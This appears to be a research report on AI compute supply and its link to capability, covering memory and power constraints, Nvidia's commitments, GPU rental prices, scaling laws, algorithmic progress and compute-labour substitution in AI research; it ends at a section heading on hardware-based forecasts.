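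HBM output can grow much faster than 23 per cent a year for a while, because makers can switch production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Suppose, for illustration, that HBM takes a quarter of all memory wafers, that the total grows by 23 per cent a year and that wafers for HBM double every year. HBM would then take 41 per cent of wafers after one year and 66 per cent after two, and in the third year it would need more wafers than the industry produces. Samsung says that the next types of HBM will use larger chips and stack more of them, so each wafer will yield fewer stacks.

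Memory is therefore the component most likely to see its supply slow down before the new plants open. Designers can reduce the effect by getting more out of each gigabyte. If a Rubin needs as much memory as a GB300, the same HBM supply supports about 3.5 times the peak 8-bit speed, or 2.2 times the capacity for agents.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had commitments of $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. The company attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts.

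| Nvidia's fiscal year | Commitments due ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2027 (from November 2026 to January 2027) | 69 |
| 2028 (to January 2028) | 203 |
| 2029 (to January 2029) | 92 |
| 2030 and later | 26 |

The $203 billion that Nvidia has committed to spend is roughly what it would cost to make everything it expects to sell in fiscal 2028. Its revenue is heading for about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, and it expects 75 per cent more the following year, or about $742 billion. At its forecast gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent, those products would cost about $204 billion to make. Some of the parts it has committed to buy, however, will go into products it sells later.

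Nvidia's growth forecast depends on supply. In August Jensen Huang said that demand was growing by much more than 70 per cent, but that supply limited what Nvidia could promise to 70 per cent (Fortune, 2026). In November Nvidia raised the forecast to 75 per cent, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. The scale of its contracts suggests that Nvidia believes demand exceeds supply, although any seller likes to claim this.

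Higher prices will account for some of that growth. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the quarter to January because it is honouring old prices while paying more for components. It plans to charge more in fiscal 2028. In August, customers heard about server price increases of more than 15 per cent, which Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* links to the cost of memory.

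Long contracts move risk from the memory makers to Nvidia, which still has to pay if demand falls. Makers that are sure of a buyer have more reason to build factories. The contracts also leave less capacity for Nvidia's competitors. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Huang worried in August about how many wafers and how much memory Nvidia had promised to buy, because large cloud companies were turning to other chips.

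### Electricity and buildings

In August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed leases for nine buildings in Ohio with 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, most of which OpenAI will rent for 20 years. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready for use. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in fiscal 2029, which begins early in 2028. Even a project with a tenant, a chip supplier and a guarantor thus needs about 1.5 to 2.5 years from the deal to its first working building, whereas the chips to fill it take months.

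New AI chips will also need a lot of power compared with those already installed. The world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026. DIGITIMES's forecasts imply that Nvidia will ship about 16.8 million accelerators in 2026 and 2027, which will draw 35 gigawatts if each needs as much as an installed GB200. S&P Global Energy estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to house the GPU servers it expects companies to ship. That estimate looks low next to 35 gigawatts for one supplier in two years, unless S&P excluded buildings already under construction or assumed that sales will slow.

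Nvidia's financing plans suggest that it takes this limit seriously. Colette Kress, its finance chief, told analysts in November that land, electricity and building shells would be a priority in future financing deals. A chip company would have little reason to use its credit on buildings if its customers could easily find them.

If power were already the tightest limit, chips would pile up in warehouses while rents rose for chips that already had electricity. Rental prices therefore help distinguish a power shortage from weak demand.

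### Rental prices

A GPU normally becomes cheaper to rent as newer ones appear. Rents fell in the first months of 2026 but recovered in spring and then rose sharply, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports the increases since January, which the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated from data collected by Ornn, a trading platform for computing. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its list prices on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

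| Chip | Change in rent, January to October 2026 | Nebius's hourly price before and after |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | +35% | $3.85, then $4.50 |
| H200 | +160% | $4.50, then $5.40 |
| B200 | +120% | $7.15, then $8.50 |
| B300 | not given | $7.85, then $9.50 |

The direction of H100 rental prices is clearer than their level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the price was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Large customers pay privately negotiated prices that no index fully captures.

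In November rents for AI chips fell and some servers went unsold. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, an executive at an inference company said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Ornn's more systematic data show that the B200's hourly rent fell 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November.

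One likely cause of the unsold servers and falling rents, which a power shortage can't explain together, is a new American export rule. In November the US government began to require its permission for shipments of advanced chips to four countries in South-East Asia, and announced limits on renting such chips to Chinese companies from abroad. The head of Liquid Compute, a startup building a computing exchange, says in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* that Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese tenants suddenly had spare capacity. His company's index of rents for the B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, which was still 58 per cent higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier.

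SpaceX made the sharpest price cut, lowering its rate for small, short-term clusters of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, which was still more than Nebius charged for B300s. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* cites New Street Research, an analyst firm, which thinks SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to those of its large ones. By 28 November, another index showed B200 rental prices rising again and B300 prices still falling, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A few weeks of mixed prices make it harder to believe that demand is unlimited at current prices, but they don't establish that the shortage is over.

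### Tokens supplied and tokens wanted

In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla tried to measure the gap between supply and demand. They estimated how many tokens all the world's GB200s and GB300s at the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. Those chips made up about 40 per cent of AI computing power. They calculated how long the arithmetic and the data movement would each take, and based the estimate on the slower of the two.

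Emberson and Sevilla then adjusted their model to fit 111 real test runs from InferenceX, in which the chips reached about 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 per cent of their memory bandwidth. With this correction, the chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second. The range is wide because long requests take far more work than short ones. For a fixed AI model, they estimate that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year.

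Emberson and Sevilla base their estimate of demand on the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, of whom perhaps 47 per cent use AI every day. If those 14 million people each used about a million output tokens a day, as Meta's employees do, they would need some 160 million tokens a second. If each spent the $300 a day that some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed, they would need about 4 billion tokens a second. To estimate growth, Emberson and Sevilla use token counts from Google and an estimate for all providers, both of which rose about tenfold in a year.

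If demand grows 10-fold each year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold a year. Demand that starts at a fifth of supply would then catch up in about 18 months. Emberson and Sevilla call their estimates highly uncertain. They don't know how large the models behind the token counts are, and they leave out efficiency improvements, which let smaller models replace large ones. Apple's $300 is also a spending limit, and engineers may use much less.

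The tenfold growth figure counts tokens that companies produced, so supply must have grown tenfold too, presumably through smaller models, better software and the use of idle chips. The figure therefore cannot show that demand exceeded supply in the past, and it would support the prediction of a crunch only if those other sources of growth ran out. Chip rents rose steeply in the months after the essay appeared, which fits the prediction, although higher memory prices may have contributed.

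### Who pays

The hyperscalers spent $156.1 billion on capital equipment in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) puts expected spending by the five largest at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. That would be growth of about 63 per cent, close to the recent pace.

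Nvidia finances some of its own sales. In the summer of 2026 it held about $99 billion of shares in other companies, which Tunguz (2026), an investor, describes as stakes in AI startups and cloud companies that buy its chips. He also notes that customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45. By November, Nvidia stood to lose up to $118 billion on guarantees it had made, including $105 billion for the Ohio campus, though it had not yet had to pay out on any of them.

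A purchase that Nvidia helped to finance is weaker evidence of demand than one a customer made with its own money. But such purchases can't account for most of Nvidia's sales. Even if companies had spent all $99 billion on Nvidia's products in one year, that would be less than a quarter of its revenue. The guarantees carry a different risk. Nvidia would have to pay them when AI companies were in trouble, while its own sales were falling and it still owed its suppliers for chips and memory.

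Borrowing conditions differ greatly between companies. SpaceX borrowed $40 billion to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a blog post that predicts a crash, puts the yield on CoreWeave's bonds at about 18 per cent. If that is right, lenders see a serious risk that CoreWeave will default.

Nvidia responds to doubts about returns by saying that its largest customers' revenue has grown faster as they add GPUs, and that their profit margins have widened. Cloud companies also have more than $2 trillion of contracted work still to deliver. These are real sales, but customers can end some of the contracts early. SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic and Google, for example, let the customer leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

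The profit margins also depend on how long companies assume their chips will last. A company spreads the price of a chip over the chip's expected life rather than counting it all as a cost in the year of purchase. Suppose its chip purchases grow by 60 per cent a year and reach $100 billion this year. It would report a cost of about $42 billion if it assumed a six-year life, and $67 billion if it assumed three years. Michael Burry, an investor who bets on falling share prices, accused large technology companies in 2025 of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would last, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Huang replied that Nvidia's chips are durable and in high demand among renters.

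Rents in 2026 supported Huang. For every chip model it tracked, Andreessen Horowitz found rents 9 to 143 per cent higher than if they had declined steadily over six years. The firm invests in AI companies, but the old chips' earnings are easy to check. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 that customers rent for 80 per cent of the time brings in about $19,000 a year. Its electricity costs about $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so rents could fall very far before an owner would switch it off.

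Earning back the purchase price is harder, though the shortage has helped. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 with 8-bit numbers, so its rent of $7.19 an hour is equivalent to $3.13 for the speed of one H100. The H100's actual rent of $2.74 is close to that. If plentiful supply halved the B300's rent, nobody doing 8-bit work would pay much more than $1.56 an hour for an H100. Older chips compare much worse for agents running large models. Burry could therefore still turn out to be right about chips bought in 2026, which may still be in use after the shortage ends.

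### If supply stopped growing

The full difference between a growing supply and a stalled one takes a few years to appear. The table starts from a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year, as the world's stock has. The middle row assumes that price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year.

| What happens to yearly sales | Growth of the stock in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
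| Computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 15.6× |
| Spending stays flat, but chips improve | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 4.7× |
| Computing power sold stays flat | 1.6× | 1.4× | 1.3× | 2.8× |

In late 2026 the evidence suggested that the first row would apply for at least another year. Nvidia had ordered enough parts to support 75 per cent more revenue, and its largest customers were expected to raise their spending by more than 60 per cent. If price-performance keeps improving at its recent pace, 75 per cent more spending on chips would buy 2.3 to 2.6 times as much new computing power. Higher memory prices could push the result below that range.

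A memory shortage would slow this growth gradually, and rents would stay high because customers would still be competing for chips. A loss of confidence among lenders and investors could slow it much faster, because data-centre companies can cut their orders within a few months. Rents would then fall even though the supply of new chips had stopped growing. Low rents would therefore help a developer that needed computing power that year, but could be a bad sign for how much it would have three years later.

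## Experiments and observations on how compute becomes capability

Researchers can find out how much extra compute improves a model by training many small models that differ only in size and data. Companies train their largest models once and publish little about them, so researchers have to infer the effect of compute on those models from test scores.

### Scaling laws

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (weights), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. For each they recorded the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. They then fitted a formula to the results:

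L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is for limited training. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly the penalties shrink. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.

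The team also used two methods that don't need the formula. In one, they fixed nine compute budgets and found the best model size for each. With every method, they found that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as much data when compute grows tenfold.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. The improvement was a gain in algorithmic efficiency, since it required no extra hardware.

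The constants in the published formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, and rounding one of the exponents made the fit worse. The published confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

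The corrected constants support the main advice, which was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other two methods had recommended that ratio and Chinchilla used it, but the original constants gave about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis in other ways and found its advice robust.

With the corrected constants, the formula is:

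L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table starts from Chinchilla and multiplies model size and data equally.

| Compute | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Loss above the minimum, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (5.9 × 10²³ FLOP) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
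| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 2.7 per cent, or by 3.5 per cent with the original constants. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining loss above the minimum. Grok 4's estimated compute was about 850 times Chinchilla's, close to the multiple in the last row. But the lower rows are far outside the range of the training runs used to fit the formula, and they assume that a developer can find 44 trillion tokens of equally good text.

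### From loss to useful skills

A 2.7 per cent lower loss raises the model's typical probability for the correct next token (the geometric mean) only from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. Small improvements can add up over a long task. Suppose a program has to get 100 steps right in a row and has a 2 per cent chance of failing at each one. It completes 13 per cent of its tasks. If its error rate per step falls by a third, it completes 26 per cent. On a task with a single step, the same improvement would raise its success rate only from 98 to 98.7 per cent.

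However, nobody can calculate such error rates from the loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with, say, fixing a program. It also depends on the collection of text, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, so losses on different collections aren't comparable. Developers can also make a model much more useful after pretraining, its initial training on text, by teaching it to follow instructions.

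Test scores are closer to what users care about. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among models from the same developer and period, ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score from 10 to 20 per cent, from 50 to 69, or from 90 to 95. How many points the same increase in compute adds therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is for the model.

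### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This made models much better at reasoning and at working as agents, but nobody had scaling laws for it as good as those for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and fitted an S-shaped curve to its success on problems they had held back:

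R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and b is the steepness of the curve. If b is 1, for example, a developer gets half of the gain at C_mid, 91 per cent with ten times that compute and 99 per cent with a hundred times.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the results from the next 50,000 followed it closely. That tests the curve over only a doubling of compute, though, and the ceiling applies to one model with one set of training data. A larger model had a higher ceiling.

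Different training methods also had different ceilings, and some that did well with little compute fell behind with more. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. If the fitted curve is right, more compute could never have taken the 16-bit version past 52 per cent.

Other experiments found different regular patterns. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a power law, with no S-shaped bend, for mathematical reasoning in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more from the same amount of compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers agents in two computer games, and its laws predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The predictions worked much better for Elo scores, which rate players by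 whom they beat, than for average points in the game, so how predictable progress looks depends partly on how researchers measure it.

Reinforcement learning started from a very small share of training compute, so for a while developers could improve models by scaling it up without adding much to the total. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. It could have used ten times as much while raising its total training compute by only about a third. Another tenfold increase would have multiplied the new total by 3.5. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3, so it quickly used up much of the room for increases that add little to the total.

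### More computing per answer

A developer can also use compute after training by letting a model work longer on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and added older data from two cybersecurity tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the limit per attempt was 10 million tokens instead of the typical 1 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, the limit rose from 64,000 to 5 million.

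Larger budgets substantially improved results on these two benchmarks, on computer tasks in TerminalBench, and in cybersecurity, but helped less elsewhere. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a test with a small budget can understate progress between generations. Some of the gains came from conditions that users may not have. In half of the trials, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and could try again up to 999 times. The FrontierMath results also come from only 12 problems.

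Letting an agent work longer also has diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures how often an agent with a larger budget produces a better solution than one with a smaller budget, for budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The simplest way to use a larger budget is to make several independent attempts and keep the best. If one agent makes ten attempts and the other makes one, the best of the eleven comes from the first agent ten times out of eleven. Odds of ten to one equal 400 Elo points, so independent attempts gain 400 points with every tenfold increase in tokens.

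Agents can do better than this by building on their earlier work, and at first they did. Later they gained less from each tenfold increase in tokens, until starting several separate sessions was a better use of tokens than continuing one. Every agent still improved up to the largest budget. But Elo points don't measure how much better a solution is, so a 400-point gain could be a large or tiny practical improvement.

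Compute used to generate an answer improves only that answer, unlike training compute, which benefits every later user of the model. A chip shortage can therefore limit what most customers get from a model long after its developer has shown what it can do with a large amount of compute per answer.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

From 2012 to 2023, developers used more compute and better methods. Researchers compare the two by expressing a better method as a compute-equivalent gain. A method that achieves the same results with a tenth of the compute has a tenfold gain.

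Gundlach and colleagues start from the best-known estimate, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of models. That paper put the total algorithmic gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, or 2.8-fold a year, while compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute supplied a little over 60 per cent of the combined growth. But the developers with the most compute may also have had the best methods, and Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could cut the algorithmic gain about tenfold.

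Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They removed well-known improvements from a small transformer one by one and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, gives 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Even with published estimates for innovations they had not tested, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold.

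They argue that most of the missing gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale. The larger one was the move from LSTMs, the type of network most language models used before, to transformers. In small experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach a modest target for the loss, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain for early transformers. The other change, the move to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, contributed a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured logarithmically, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it.

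That is a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, so a small error in the slope would lead to a very large error at their scale. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when the researchers changed the gap between the two slopes by 25 per cent. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the gap, since far fewer people have worked on scaling LSTMs.

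If the gain from a new algorithm grows with compute, progress cannot be cleanly divided between the two. Suppose a new method gives a tenfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that the gain doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. A developer that moves to 10²² FLOP then gets a 40-fold gain from the same method. Someone comparing models by date would see algorithms improve fourfold, although nobody had invented anything in the meantime. That improvement required more chips, which would have been much less useful without the new method.

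The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, need about half the compute of ordinary transformers. If developers train these models with more compute each year, the models' measured efficiency rises 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary transformers.

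Mertens and colleagues find that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of frontier models. Below the frontier, better methods matter a lot. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the study period. Compute efficiency could also vary between models from the same developer, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles after adjusting for release period.

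Their frontier result relies on a doubtful comparison. The best early model in their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. They also estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the best late model. Training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute grew at most 600-fold. By their regression, compute would then explain about a quarter less of the improvement than they report.

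*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects newer estimates. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026) tried to include everything from pretraining to the final model, and got very different rates. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the compute needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
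|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected innovations in pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, late 2022 to early 2025 | about 3.5× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reaching GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | about 2.5× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All of training | 3.5× |
| Ho (2026) | All of training | 10× |

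The GPT-2 figure is evidence against the idea that most gains require ever larger scale, because the target stayed fixed and small. But it covers a mostly later period, and many people have worked hard on this particular target. The tenfold estimate may include techniques such as reinforcement learning that hardly affect pretraining loss. Any recent estimate is also uncertain, because developers have published very little about their models' compute since 2024.

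### Capability indices and time horizons

Individual benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have built measures that cover a longer period. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

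Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the index rises by 6.5 points when compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7), or 15 points when it grows tenfold. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the expected rise is:

6.5 × ln 5 + 6.5 × ln 3 = 10.5 + 7.1 = 17.6 points a year

The actual rise has been about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, so the sum is roughly right. With tenfold algorithmic progress, the sum would be about 25 points, which is far too high. By the same formula, the yearly gain of 1.3 to 1.5 times in computing per dollar accounts for only 1.7 to 2.6 points. Most of the contribution from compute would then come from higher spending, longer runs and better use of the chips.

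This agreement is weaker than it looks. Before April 2024 the index rose only about 8 points a year, although training compute was growing about as fast as it did later. A stable relation between compute and capability can't explain why the index then rose nearly twice as fast. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is a more likely explanation. The slope of 6.5 also comes from a comparison across models, and newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Unless the comparison fully separates the two, the slope includes some of the effect of better methods.

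*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, models capability as k × log(compute) + b. Its main model assumes that better algorithms raise b, which gives every developer the same number of points regardless of its compute, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues dispute. The paper also considers that better algorithms might raise k. In that case, a developer with more compute gains more from each innovation, and a developer whose compute stays the same may gain much less than the historical trend suggests.

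METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though it later lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May it reported only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, because it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

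METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are about four months. Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 157 days, so horizons grew a little more slowly than compute over the whole period but faster since 2024.

Any two quantities that grow exponentially will correlate closely over time, whether or not one causes the other. While training compute grew, frontier developers also expanded their staff two- to threefold a year, bought better data, expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more tokens per task. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would need leading models trained with the same methods and very different amounts of compute, or with the same amount of compute and very different methods.

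### GPT-5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of capability rising while training compute fell. It was the most capable model of its time, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

Improved reasoning is the most likely explanation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from ordinary to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute. Users pay for part of this gain, because a reasoning model produces many more tokens before it answers. GPT-4.5 is also a weak baseline. Mertens and colleagues found that it used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models, though their compute figure for it looks too high, which would exaggerate the inefficiency.

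GPT-5 is not evidence that OpenAI could have made the same progress without more chips. The company was still expanding its total computing power very quickly in 2025, and needed much of it to serve reasoning models and develop new methods. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Josh You that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. A smaller final run may therefore come from a larger research programme.

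### Compute as an input to research

If chips became scarce, developers might compensate with more researchers, or with AI systems doing research. Whether this works depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher may need fewer experiments to find a better method, but someone eventually has to train a model to test it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ, between compute and labour in AI research, which describes how easily one can replace the other. In their model, how fast algorithms improve depends on research effort, which combines research compute and labour. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if it is below 1, compute sets an upper limit on research effort, however much labour is available.

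The table shows the difference for a developer that adds AI researchers but no compute for experiments. It assumes that compute and labour start out equally important.

| Labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1 per cent fall in this relative price goes with a 2 per cent rise in compute per employee, σ is 2. Their 27 yearly observations gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that developers can substitute between compute and researchers quite easily.

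Their second version of the model gave the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so experiments become more expensive even while chips get cheaper. Developers still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

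The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed every developer's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second version, so the estimate of σ depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices and contains no real information about experiments. The first version has better data, but it ignores the growing size of experiments. If the first version was correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed its answer, but it changed the answer completely.

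The experiments on training methods provide some evidence that research needs large amounts of compute. Khatri and colleagues found that a method can outperform alternatives at small scale but do worse than them at large scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a researcher limited to small runs could have badly underestimated the transformer. But scaling laws save compute by letting researchers predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. As these predictions become more reliable, a developer can run more experiments on the same chips.

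Developers could answer the question better than outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Using AI to do research takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but it leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so its results apply only if such shortages don't hold research back.

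Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without any growth in human staff or training compute. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. Progress would then speed itself up if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which its models gained 16 points. That works out at 9 per cent a point:

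4^(1/16) = 1.09

With the slope of 6.5 points, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 0.6 per cent, which would then raise efficiency by the same amount. Each round would be smaller than the last. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of the company's own staff and is probably too high, so the true effect may be weaker. The effect seems to be growing as models improve, but if experiments are hard to replace, it will shrink again as developers add AI researchers faster than chips.

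## Forecasts that use hardware as an input, and how earlier ones turned out

To predict AI progress from hardware, a forecaster has to estimate how fast compute will grow, how much of it will go into training and what that training will achieve. Several such forecasts are now old enough to check. Forecasters predicted the chips fairly well, but were less accurate about how much companies would spend and how quickly training methods would improve.

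### A doubling every 3.4 months

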